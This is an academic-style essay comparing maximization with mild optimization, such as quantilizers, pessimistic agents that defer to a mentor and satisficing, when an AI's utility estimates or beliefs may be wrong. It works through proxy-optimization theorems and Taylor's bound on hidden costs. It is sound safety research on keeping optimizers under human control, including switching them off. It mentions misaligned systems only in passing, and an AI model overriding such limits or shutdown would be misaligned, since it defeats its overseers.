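The reply is correct. The regress shows that adding levels helps only if the added hypotheses include something near the truth, not that Bayesian reasoning is incoherent. Suppose the 1,000-plan agent divides its confidence equally between an error of standard deviation 2 and one of 10. A score of 30 is about 13 standard deviations out under the first hypothesis and 3 under the second, so the agent becomes practically certain of the second, values the plan at 0.3 and avoids the disaster. Now suppose it divides its confidence equally between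 2 and 3. It becomes practically certain of 3, values the plan at 3, and takes it. The score is more than 9 standard deviations out even under the hypothesis it now accepts, which is good reason to suspect that both are wrong. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses the agent has, so the agent's posterior doesn't reflect how poorly both fit.

Compte and Postlewaite instead propose that the agent compare a few simple rules and use the one that does best on average across similar situations. In one of their models, one alternative is easy to evaluate and the other hard. A naive rule takes whichever has the higher estimate, while a cautious rule takes the hard one only if its estimate is higher by some margin. When the hard alternative is worse on average and the estimates are noisy enough, the cautious rule does better, even for someone indifferent to risk. If the agent's sense of which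 alternative is hard is unrelated to its errors, the naive rule is best. So caution still depends on knowing something about where the errors are. Compte and Postlewaite assume that the agent can tell which of its rules works better, perhaps by learning, but a disaster that has never happened gives it nothing to learn from.

### Unawareness and low probability

An agent that gives a disaster a probability of 0.1% can still raise that probability when it sees evidence. Suppose a test comes out positive 99 times as often for disastrous plans as for sound ones, and the exotic plan tests positive. The probability of disaster rises from 0.1% to about 9%, well above the 3.5% that is enough to stop the agent. If the agent gives the disaster a probability of zero, no result can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and any multiple of zero is zero. If the agent has no concept of the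 disaster, it doesn't know what the test detects.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this predicament limited awareness. They define a person as aware of a possibility in a given decision if they could take it into account without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Limited awareness therefore includes possibilities that have slipped a person's mind as well as ones nobody has thought of yet. The global greenhouse effect was beyond the science of the early industrialists' day, so they didn't assign it any probability, even a low one, when they decided to burn coal. In one of the book's examples, a conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth might ignore the cactus, but not that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself.

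Awareness can grow in two ways. A tenant deciding whether to keep renting may consider that next year's rent will rise, or that it won't. If the tenant then realizes that the landlord might sell the apartment, this adds a new possibility, which Steele and Stefánsson call expansion. If the tenant realizes that interest rates also matter, each existing possibility splits into several, which they call refinement. The loss of 100 in the example is an expansion.

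### Catch-alls

The standard way to leave room for unforeseen possibilities is to add a catch-all, a hypothesis that something else happens. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can have a catch-all covering every other way the world might be, since knowing what it contains would require some grasp of the full set of possibilities. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for the possibilities a person suspects they have left out.

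With this device, an expected utility maximizer can be cautious about the unforeseen. Their example is solar radiation management, a technique for counteracting climate change whose global effects nobody can fully predict. A policy-maker might prefer to use it in every scenario she can describe and still decide against it, because she thinks the scenarios she can't describe are probable and bad enough. Her decision maximizes expected utility once she counts the catch-all. If her choices are consistent, an observer could work out from them roughly how bad she thinks the unforeseen is.

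That helps the stopgap theorist, because it shows that caution about unknown unknowns doesn't by itself conflict with maximizing. It helps a designer less, because the designer has to supply the numbers. Suppose the catch-all for the exotic plan has probability c and utility x, and the agent otherwise values the plan at 6. It will decline the plan if 6(1 − c) + cx is below 2.3. This requires x to be below −31 if c is 10%, and below −364 if c is 1%. Experience may help with choosing c. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models a decision maker who has beliefs about encountering something novel and revises them as familiar things keep turning up. An agent that has met surprises in 6 of 200 trials could reasonably expect another about 3% of the time. But experience is little guide to x, because a record of surprises doesn't include those that would have ended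 the record.

Even the sign of x is open, because the unforeseen can be good. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people go to film festivals partly in the hope of discovering kinds of film they have never heard of. Ordinary plans can have unforeseen effects too. If the agent gives both plans a catch-all with the same probability and utility, the two cancel and the agent takes the exotic plan, whatever that probability and utility are. The catch-all makes the agent cautious only if the agent believes that unforeseen effects are worse, or more likely, when a plan is unfamiliar. That belief is plausible, and most of the caution comes from it.

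### What happens when awareness grows

Suppose the designers do think of the disaster, perhaps just before the agent acts. How should its beliefs change? Bayes' rule has no answer, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities that the agent already had. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this case. They derive it from axioms about choice, including the axiom that a person's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts are under consideration. The rule is that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. For any two events E and F that the agent was already aware of,

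P₁(E)/P₁(F) = P₀(E)/P₀(F),

where P₀ is the probability before the discovery and P₁ the probability after it. If the agent thought that a plan had a 60% chance of a gain and a 40% chance of breaking even, and now gives disaster 10%, the others become 54% and 36%.

The rule doesn't fix the 10%, and the result in the example depends on whether that number is above 3.5%. Critics also doubt the part that the rule does fix. In an invented case, someone gives equal probability to a delivery arriving on time and arriving late, then realizes that the delivery date might be a public holiday, which they had not thought about. This adds no new outcome, but it makes late arrival more probable relative to arrival on time. In an abstract for a talk at Stockholm University, Stefánsson says that he and Steele find the principle "not generally fitting" and defend a more restricted one. Steele and Stefánsson's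 *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* examines how far the Bayesian habit of changing beliefs conservatively can extend to ideas a person has never had before. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. He argues that one has to work out how the set of possibilities has changed before applying any rule for revising the probabilities.

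Defenders have also loosened the rule. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) allows a change in beliefs to combine expanded awareness with ordinary learning, and treats reverse Bayesianism as the special case with no ordinary learning. That would cover the holiday case if discovering the possibility is also evidence about lateness. Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), with a co-author, let a discovery rule out states the person used to think possible.

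Someone may also choose which possibilities to point out to the agent. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a principal who offers a contract but doesn't know the other side's costs and hasn't conceived of some of their possible levels. She may be wrong to extend her beliefs to everything the other side mentions, because its reasons for mentioning something are also informative. The paper therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to the cost levels she can't rule out after the disclosure. It also requires her to be wary, meaning she must give at least some of the newly disclosed levels a positive probability.

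An agent can apply these rules to a possibility only after someone has raised it, which for the exotic plan may be after the loss has occurred.

### From unawareness to mildness

Unawareness weakens the stopgap view, because an agent that can't tell what is missing from its beliefs can't follow the instruction to correct them. But unawareness doesn't by itself show that the agent should choose mildly. With the uniform base distribution and q = 0.01, the quantilizer again draws from ten plans, one of them exotic. If that plan loses 100, the quantilizer averages about −8.3. That is far better than the −100 that a maximizer with the wrong beliefs gets, but worse than the −0.1 average from picking a plan completely at random.

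The best q is now around 0.25, up from 0.008 in the version without a disaster. At that value, the quantilizer gets about 0.5. To choose q well, the designer has to know roughly how bad the disaster is and how many plans lead to it. A designer who hasn't conceived of the disaster has no reason to move away from 0.008. So the quantilizer limits the damage from an unforeseen error, but choosing q well requires some of the same knowledge that the maximizer lacked.

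An agent can also be cautious without choosing at random. It could refuse any plan whose score is far outside the range it has seen before and take the best ordinary plan, which would get 2.3 every time. Or it could refer such plans to a person. Both policies assume that unforeseen harm is most likely in unfamiliar plans, and neither gives a reason to pick the third-best ordinary plan over the best. Demski's account of quantilization is close to these policies. He presents it as a fairly direct result of trying to stay among familiar plans, and the random draw is a means to that.

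Sampling has an advantage when the disastrous plan looks familiar. If the plan that loses 100 had scored 4.7, just above the best of the others, a filter for strange scores would miss it and a maximizer would always choose it. The quantilizer would choose it one time in ten. How often a dangerous plan would score just above the rest depends on whether something in the search puts it there.

### A pessimistic agent

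*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a more developed alternative. Its agent is a reinforcement learner, which learns from the rewards it receives as it acts. The agent has a prior over world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards for any course of action, and it updates by Bayes' rule. At each step it keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. The agent can also hand the decision to a mentor, a person or a policy known to be safe. It does this when the mentor seems likely to do much better, with some randomness in when it asks, and whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

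In a simplified version of the 1,000-plan example, the agent has two models. The exotic plan is worth 6 in the first and loses 100 in the second. If the second model has a probability of 3%, an expected value maximizer values the plan at 2.8 and takes it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.98 has to keep both models, so it declines. With β = 0.95, it keeps only the first model and takes the plan. It would do so even if the second model had a probability of 4%, at which the maximizer would decline. The pessimistic agent completely ignores dangers below its cut-off, so it is more cautious than a maximizer only if β is high enough.

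The main safety result is that, for any event E in a broad class and a β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one to make E happen for the first time. The designers don't need to describe E or even to have thought of it. The proof pairs the true world-model with a copy that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E has never happened, the evidence fits both equally well, so the copy's probability relative to the original doesn't change. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers. Any policy that is about to cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another or asks the mentor.

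The chance that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the copy. If w is one in a million, bringing this bound down to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. The agent can therefore be pessimistic about an event nobody has described only if its prior already gives weight to a model in which that event is a disaster. Its set of models is so large that it can account for dangers its designers may be unaware of. Cohen and Hutter assume that the set also contains the true environment. They suggest using all computable world-models, in a broad sense, which makes that assumption close to harmless but the agent impossible to run. They offer the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

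The agent avoids good novelties along with bad ones, at least until the mentor shows it that the good ones are good. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run its performance at least matches the mentor's and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero, but they have no bound on how long this takes. They also mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

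The pessimistic agent is a rival to mild optimization that never chooses its own actions at random. Only its decision to consult the mentor is random. It also doesn't match how often the mentor takes each action. If the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 1/2, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is. A high β does make it unlikely to do anything the mentor would never do. Within that limit, it optimizes as hard as it can by a pessimistic standard, and unknown unknowns give no obvious reason to want anything milder.

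### What people do and cannot explain

The strongest argument for the quantilizer may be its base distribution. The calculation above used a uniform one, which contains no information about safety. Suppose instead the base distribution records how often experienced people choose each plan, and they choose the exotic plan one time in 100,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then takes it at most one time in 1,000. The expected loss from the disaster is no more than 0.1, and the quantilizer gets about 1.8 on average.

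People who avoid the plan needn't know what is wrong with it. They may avoid it out of custom, because their teachers did, or because those who tried something like it stopped. In that case their behavior contains information that no one could have written into a prior as a hypothesis about harm. The designer also needs only to believe that the average harm from what people ordinarily do is tolerable, which is a much less specific judgement than a catch-all requires. That average includes harms nobody has described.

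A Bayesian agent can use the same information. It might reason that when people avoid a plan with a high score, the plan probably has something wrong with it. If it assigns a probability above 3.5% to an unexplained loss of 100, it takes the best ordinary plan and gets 2.3, which is more than the quantilizer gets. An agent could also rule out every plan that people choose less than one time in 10,000 and maximize over the rest, with the same result. The base distribution is thus a source of evidence that an agent can use without sampling from it. However, the first agent needs a number for how bad unexplained avoidance is, while the quantilizer needs only the frequencies and q.

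The information has limits in either form. A designer will usually have to learn the base distribution from examples, and the learned version can be wrong. If it puts the exotic plan at one in 1,000 when the real figure is one in 100,000, the quantilizer takes the plan up to one time in ten. Familiar actions are also safe only as long as the world doesn't change much. Demski thinks sampling from the base distribution would keep the world familiar if the quantilizer's own actions were the main thing that could change it, as they might be if it were the only powerful AI, but he doesn't call that assumption wholly reasonable. People can also go on misjudging what is safe when the harm is slow or spread out. A base distribution drawn from what early industrialists did would have given burning coal a very high probability, so a quantilizer built on it would have burned coal too.

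## Agents with limited computation

Even if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, the agent may be unable to use them, because working out what each one implies for each plan can take more time than any machine has. According to the online essay *Against strong bayesianism*, an ideal Bayesian would in effect simulate every logically possible universe, so we shouldn't expect to learn much about thinking by studying ideal Bayesians.

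The argument for the stopgap view establishes what an ideal agent would do, but a designer has to build a limited one. A limited agent that maximizes an approximation of expected true utility will favor the options it overestimates, so defenders of the stopgap view still need to justify it for limited agents.

The forum post *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning* describes a remedy that takes little computation: subtract a margin for error from every estimate before maximizing. The margin must grow with the number of options the agent compares. Among 40 options, one is likely to look better than it is by about two standard deviations, so the margin is two standard deviations. Among 1,000 options, it is about three. With that larger margin, the best ordinary plan drops from 4.6 to 1.6 and the exotic plan from 30 to 0, so the agent takes the ordinary plan. The margin helps only if the agent knows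 roughly how unreliable each of its estimates is. An agent that believes the exotic plan's error has a standard deviation of 2, rather than 10, subtracts only 6 and takes the exotic plan.

### Neth's dilemma

Decision theory recommends maximizing a utility function, but someone has to supply that function. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) presents this as a dilemma. A broad utility function, sensitive to everything that matters, could be right, but nobody can write it down and compute with it. A narrow one, which might depend only on money, is easy to write down, but Neth argues that maximizing it eventually reduces true utility.

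His argument against narrow functions builds on a model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). A state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all the features, and the proxy depends on only some of them. Each state requires some amount of resources, and limited resources rule out some states. True utility, the proxy and the resources required are continuous functions, and each increases with every feature it depends on.

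Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on a feature the proxy counts would raise the proxy, so the original state didn't maximize it. The omitted features fall only because they compete with the proxy's features for resources, and the proof assumes nothing about how the optimizer searches.

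In Neth's example, people care equally about two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and the feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the optimizer maximizes x alone, it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. Someone who started with 3 of each would see their total fall from 6 to about 4.25.

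How the total changes before x reaches its maximum depends on the optimizer. Suppose the optimizer starts with x and y both at 2 and takes resources from y only when it has no others left. It can raise x to 4 without touching y, which lifts the total from 4 to 6. Raising x further, to its maximum of 4.25, uses up all of y, and the total falls to 4.25. An optimizer that stopped at about 94% of the highest possible proxy value would have kept the total at 6.

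### When the minimum is bad

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that driving the omitted features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". If true utility is x + 2y and each unit of either feature takes the same resources, the best policy is to put all resources into y, and optimizing a proxy that counts only y leads to that policy.

They therefore add a condition, compactness. Roughly, it requires that for any given level of utility, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. Under this condition, maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, as long as some omitted feature can fall low enough. Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but whose proxy covers only revenue and engagement.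 True utility rises at first, levels off and then drops, and the same happens with every other pair of features.

Neth thinks the condition is too weak because the lowest possible values may not be low enough for the harm to occur. In his example, compactness holds, but someone who starts with 2 of each feature gains 0.25 when the optimizer maximizes x. He also thinks the condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can surely fail under those too.

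Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The example satisfies Minimal Balance from any starting point, but Actual Balance only from the better one, with 3 of each feature. Neth's own illustration is a university department that maximizes its publication count. A small drop in the papers' significance may be acceptable, but if significance falls to the minimum, no number of papers will make up for it.

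Actual Balance is plausible where things already go fairly well, but where they go badly, optimizing even a crude proxy may help, as it does for someone who starts with 2 of each. Neth also admits that his results concern the long run and don't cover how quickly the harm arrives. A weak optimizer may never get far enough to cause harm. He expects the problem to get worse for AI as training uses more computation, because a stronger optimizer gets further.

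Neth's model covers only proxies that leave a feature out completely, and he notes that a proxy may instead count every feature with the wrong weights. In his example, wrong weights can do much less harm than leaving a feature out. A proxy that counts y at half its true weight leads to x at about 3.74 and y at about 2.74, for a total of 6.47, close to the best possible. A weight of one tenth still gives a total of 5.05. The optimizer pushes y to 0 only when the weight is 1/19 or less. So a designer who can't write a perfect utility function can still give beauty some weight, as Armstrong's agent did with variables that people might care about. But the agent must be able to predict how its actions affect beauty, and Neth's main reason for using proxies is that people can't measure some of the things that matter.

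### Three ways out

Neth considers three ways out of the dilemma and finds a problem with each. One is to start from preferences instead of a utility function. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms of decision theory, it acts as if maximizing some utility function, and nobody has to write one down. But the axioms don't restrict what that function values, so an AI system could satisfy them all and still kill everyone. Having the system learn people's preferences is no easier, since that amounts to learning their utility function.

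Another option is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the change in true utility per unit of resources spent on it. At each step, the designer gives the optimizer a proxy containing the most and least sensitive features, and the optimizer holds all the others fixed. The optimizer then moves resources from the least sensitive feature to the most sensitive, and under the model's assumptions the process converges on the best state. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and how true utility responds to it, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. The optimizer also has to avoid disturbing features that may be unobservable, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agree is hard to do reliably. They also show that people who update the proxy at regular intervals can guarantee improvement only if the optimizer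 doesn't waste resources and is slow enough not to move too far between updates.

What Neth calls chill optimization requires less, because people only have to notice when true utility falls, not measure it. They choose the best proxy they can find, optimize it, and stop as soon as they sense that things are getting worse overall. Then they look for a better proxy and start again. Neth finds this plausible for public policy and for AI, provided that the AI lets people switch it off. But the effects of optimization may take time to appear, and other causes can hide them. In the example, if people notice the loss of beauty only when x has reached 4.2, the total has already dropped from 6 to 4.9.

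Unlike a quantilizer, chill optimization relies on feedback. It is suited to cases where harm is gradual and people can reverse it. A quantilizer makes a single choice, and its limit on risk applies to that choice. Neither of Neth's objections to chill optimization counts against the quantilizer, whose difficulty is finding a base distribution.

### Good enough

Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described a similar choice. People who build decision models can simplify the world until they can compute the optimum, or they can keep more of the real world in the model and look for a decision that is good enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows a risk of the first approach. The best decision in a simplified world may be terrible in the real one if the simplification left out something that competes for resources.

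*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) treats limits on computation as constraints on choice, like limits on how fast an animal can run. A person divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then takes the first alternative they find whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. For example, someone selling a house might accept any offer of $15,000 or more. The threshold, which Simon calls an aspiration level, rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess combinations of about eight moves and had to examine only about 100 lines of play in each.

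Simon also allowed for several values with no common measure, such as the salary, climate and pleasantness of a job. An alternative is satisfactory if it reaches a separate threshold on each value. In Neth's example, requiring at least 3 each of happiness and beauty guarantees a total of at least 6, even for someone who doesn't know how to trade one against the other. This avoids part of the dilemma, because checking each feature against a threshold takes less knowledge than weighing them all. Separate thresholds don't help with a feature nobody has listed. A satisficer has no reason to drive such a feature to its minimum, but nothing stops it from accepting a plan that does.

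Philosophers have disputed whether settling for less can itself be rational. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop searching. A careful optimizer also stops early, once the expected gain from searching further is worth less than the time, effort, and money it would take. But someone buying toothpaste would then have to estimate the chance of finding a better brand, and the estimate may not be worth the trouble. Taking a satisfactory tube makes more sense because the person's life as a whole goes better if they spend the time on something else, so satisficing about toothpaste is a way of optimizing on a larger scale.

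Schmidtz's defense doesn't extend to someone who already knows which option is better. Suppose a house seller receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time, finds both satisfactory and prefers the larger. The fact that the lower offer is satisfactory gives the seller no reason to take it, because the higher one is satisfactory too. Saving search effort can't justify a quantilizer either, because it ranks its options before it draws one. Its defenders have to argue that a higher score doesn't clearly indicate a better option. Limited computation can support that claim when the agent has no time to check its scores.

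### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian developed a more exact standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They argue that no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time to compute. A chess program that always finds the right move is of little use if it takes 10^50 times too long. An agent could instead choose its calculations optimally, but working out which calculations to run also takes time and may be harder than the original problem.

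They propose to optimize over programs. A machine M can run some set of programs, L_M. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of the history that results when program l runs on M in environments drawn from E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M.

By definition, the machine can run this program. Russell and Subramanian criticize Simon's work for lacking such a general standard, because he studied agents with aspiration levels without asking whether a different design would do better.

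In one of their examples, an agent has three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the agent acts on the best answer it has by then. Running the 7-second procedure alone gives an expected quality of 0.21, because the deadline usually comes first. Running the 2-second and then the 5-second procedure gives 0.25, which is the best any program can do. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second procedure alone gives 0.455, and no other sequence does better. Settling for a poorer answer is therefore the right design only on the slower machine.

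The same can happen with mild optimization. In an invented variant of the 1,000-plan example, each plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a trap, so there is a trap among the plans about 1% of the time. A trap loses 100 and scores just above all the ordinary plans, so its score doesn't reveal it, but a long calculation would. On a machine too slow for the calculation, a program that takes the top plan gets about 1.3 on average. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution and q = 0.01 gets 1.8, and a program that always takes the second-highest plan gets 2.1. On a faster machine, a program that checks the top plan and moves on if it is a trap gets 2.3. Of these programs, the best one the slow machine can run is the one that takes the second-highest plan, which is a mild rule.

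A defender of the stopgap view may answer that this program is a maximizer too. Given a 1% chance of a trap at the top, the second plan has the higher expected true utility, so the right beliefs would recommend it. But the slow machine doesn't need to hold those beliefs. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the program needn't represent it. The designer reasons about traps once, and the machine only follows the rule. Bounded optimality therefore keeps maximization as the standard for judging programs, but the best program may itself be mild. The philosopher Thomas Icard has also argued that limited agents can gain from choosing at random.

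If the best program for a given machine is a mild one, mildness is principled for that machine, in the sense that no other program does better by the chosen measure of success. This is less help to a designer in practice, because finding the best program is usually far harder than running it. Russell and Subramanian could do it only for simple cases such as a mail-sorting machine. The designer also needs the right distribution over environments, and a misspecified prior does the same damage here as it does inside the agent. A designer who tests many programs and keeps the one with the best measured performance is also maximizing a proxy.

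Russell and Subramanian prove a limit on this damage. If the estimated quality of every program is within ε of its true quality, the program with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best available. The same proof works for any proxy, so there is little reason for mildness if no option's score is wrong by more than ε. Strong optimization is dangerous only if some options' scores have very large errors that nobody has ruled out.

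### Would a faster machine remove the need?

In a fixed world, a limited agent can match the ideal one given enough computation. The rules of chess don't depend on which machine is playing, so a fast enough machine could search to the end of the game and would not need aspiration levels. In such a world, mildness that rests on limited computation is a stopgap that is no longer needed once the machine is fast enough.

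Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, under which a program is acceptable if it would match any rival when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, even in arbitrarily complex environments. One of their programs meets this standard by running through procedures of increasing length until an answer reaches an aspiration level. This is close to Simon's satisficing, but the aspiration level limits only the time spent computing. The program relies on its quality estimates being right, so it does not protect against a misleading proxy.

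An agent's decision problems may also get harder as its computing power grows. If other agents get faster machines too, their behavior becomes harder to predict. A trader with a new computer, for example, gains little insight into a market where the other traders have bought the same one. A more capable agent can also consider longer plans, which have more consequences to work out. The literature described here doesn't settle whether the gap to the ideal would close under these conditions. More computing power wouldn't solve all of Neth's problem, because it doesn't make beauty any easier to measure.

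Much also depends on how the extra computation is used. Suppose the machine in the trap example becomes 100 times faster and uses all its speed to score 100,000 plans instead of 1,000. There is now a 63% chance that at least one is a trap. The result of taking the top plan falls from 1.3 to about −62. Taking the second-highest plan, the best rule on the slow machine, falls from 2.1 to about −24, because there are often two traps. The quantilizer still gets 1.8, since it draws from the top 1% and the share of traps in that group hasn't changed. If the machine can also check its top plans, it gets 3.1. Of the three unchecked rules, the quantilizer is the only one its designer could safely leave in place as the machine improves, but checking now beats it by 1.3, up from 0.5.

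## Mild choice as the best guard against a worst case

On the faster machine, the quantilizer kept its value because its limit on risk doesn't depend on where the scores go wrong. The strongest case for mildness as a rule in its own right rests on that limit. Suppose a designer knows roughly how much hidden harm ordinary behavior does on average, but nothing about which options cause it. Jessica Taylor proved that a quantilizer then gets the highest proxy score of any rule that gives the same protection.

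### Taylor's bound

Let c(a) be the harm from option a that the proxy leaves out. This harm is never negative but can otherwise be anything, and neither the agent nor the designer knows it. Write E_base[c] for the average harm of an option drawn from the base distribution, and E_p[c] for the average harm when the agent chooses with probabilities p.

A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution, so p(a) ≤ base(a)/q for every option. Because c(a) is never negative, we can multiply both sides by it and add up over all options:

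E_p[c] = Σ p(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ base(a) · c(a) = E_base[c]/q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. The bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so the designer doesn't need to know the true one. If c(a) is the probability that option a causes an event, the bound means that the event is at most 1/q times as probable under the quantilizer as under the base distribution. MIRI uses the example of a system that is told to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of another terminal illness. If people almost never do such a thing, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however highly the action scores.

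### Why no other rule does better

Suppose a rule p satisfies the same inequality for every non-negative cost. If the cost is 1 for one option a and 0 for all the others, the inequality becomes p(a) ≤ base(a)/q. This holds for any option, so a rule has Taylor's protection exactly when it makes no option more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution.

The rule with the highest average proxy score under these caps gives the top-scoring option as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next option, and continues until the probabilities add up to one. The options that receive probability have a combined base probability of q, so this rule is the quantilizer. Any other rule puts some probability on a lower-scoring option while a higher-scoring one still has room, and moving that probability to the higher-scoring option would raise the average.

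This makes quantilizing principled in the first sense set out earlier, that no other rule does better given what the chooser knows. The proof doesn't use a prior over costs or assume that the agent has conceived of the harm.

### The thousand plans again

In the 1,000-plan example, with a uniform base distribution and q = 0.1, the quantilizer draws from the 100 highest-scoring plans, which are the exotic plan and 99 ordinary ones. Suppose the exotic plan has a hidden harm of 100. The average harm is 0.1 under the base distribution, 1 for the quantilizer and 100 for an agent that maximizes the score. The 99 ordinary plans are worth about 1.2 on average, so the quantilizer nets about 0.2, or about 1.2 if the exotic plan is harmless. The Bayesian agent with correct beliefs takes the best ordinary plan and gets 2.3 in both cases.

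That agent knows which kind of plan to distrust. But a designer who knows only that the average hidden cost is 0.1 has to allow for a cost of 100 on any one of the 1,000 plans, including the best ordinary one. In the last column of the table, the cost falls on whichever plan hurts the rule most.

| Rule | Exotic plan harmless | Exotic plan costs 100 | Some plan costs 100, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
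| Take the highest score | 0.3 | −99.7 | −99.7 |
| Take the best ordinary plan | 2.3 | 2.3 | −97.7 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Draw from the base distribution | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A rule that always takes the same plan makes that plan 1,000 times as probable as it is under the base distribution, so its worst case is a loss of nearly 100, however sensible the plan looks. This is why the quantilizer has to choose at random. The randomness helps only if the cost is fixed before the agent draws a plan, since an opponent who saw the draw first could place the cost on that plan.

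A designer who knows the average cost can also set q in a principled way, which Armstrong had said nobody could do. If the average cost is k, the quantilizer's guaranteed net value is the average value of the options it draws from, minus k/q. Lowering q raises both that average and the cost. The best q includes every option whose value is higher than the guarantee. In the example, k = 0.1 again gives a best q of about 0.25, with a guarantee of about 0.5. If k is 0.01, the best q is about 0.04 and the guarantee about 1.2. If k is 1, the best q is about 0.9, and the quantilizer hardly does better than copying the base distribution.

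### Letting measured reliability set q

The designer may be able to measure how well the proxy works on ordinary plans and let the result determine q. In one proposal of this kind, the agent learns from labeled examples a distribution φ(v | a), which says how plausible each value v between 0 and 1 is as the true utility of plan a. It then relies on a generalization bound, which is a ceiling on a learned model's average error on new cases from the same source as its training data. Here the bound has the form

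E_base[−log φ(V(a) | a)] ≤ B.

The quantity inside the brackets is small when φ gives high density to the plan's actual value. The designer can get such a bound by measuring the loss on held-out labeled examples and adding a margin for sampling error.

The loss can be negative, so the proposal adds a constant C that is large enough to prevent this. The loss then counts as a cost, and Taylor's inequality applies to it. If p makes no option more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution, then

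E_p[−log φ(V(a) | a)] + C ≤ (B + C)/q.

The agent considers every utility function V that satisfies this inequality and picks the p with the highest worst-case average utility. This is a maximin problem, and the cap 1/q is part of its solution. As the proxy becomes more reliable and B shrinks, the agent optimizes harder.

In worked examples, the solution is often a quantilizer. Sometimes it also leaves out the highest-scoring plans, because φ constrains their true value so loosely that it could be close to zero. If the designer instead knows an upper bound on the proxy's average absolute error, E_base|U − V| ≤ k, the solution is always exactly a quantilizer.

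This agent has a probability distribution over true utility, as the stopgap view recommends, but it doesn't maximize expected value under that distribution. It treats φ as another proxy, reliable where somebody has checked it. The main weakness is that the available bounds can be very loose. For a program that reads handwritten digits, one theoretical bound limits the error rate to about 16%, while the estimated rate is 1.8%. An agent with a bound that loose would be much milder than it needed to be.

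### Infrafunctions

A more general way to describe such agents replaces the utility function with a set of utility functions. An infrafunction is a closed convex set S of utility functions, judged by its worst member. It assigns to a choice rule p the value

F(p) = min over V in S of E_p[V].

Convex means that S contains every weighted average of its members. Including these averages adds no new worst cases, since an average can't be lower than the lowest of the things averaged. Closed means that S contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

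With one utility function, the value of a random choice is a weighted average of the values of its options, so it can't exceed the value of the best one. With several utility functions, a random choice can have a better worst-case value than any single option. Suppose one utility function gives 1 to option A and 0 to option B, and another does the reverse. Either option alone has a worst-case value of 0, but a coin toss between them has an expected value of 0.5 under both functions.

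The quantilizer comes from the set of all V with E_base|U − V| ≤ k. For a given p, the worst V in this set concentrates the whole permitted error on the option whose probability p has raised most. Lowering that option's utility by k/base(a) uses up the allowance and reduces the average by k · p(a)/base(a). So

F(p) = E_p[U] − k · max p(a)/base(a).

For any maximum ratio 1/q, the quantilizer is the p with the highest E_p[U]. An agent that maximizes this infrafunction behaves like someone who thinks their utility function is wrong in a way they'll never be able to correct, but only slightly wrong on average over ordinary options. The original work on infrafunctions focused mainly on a separate question, whether such an agent would keep its randomness if it could rewrite itself.

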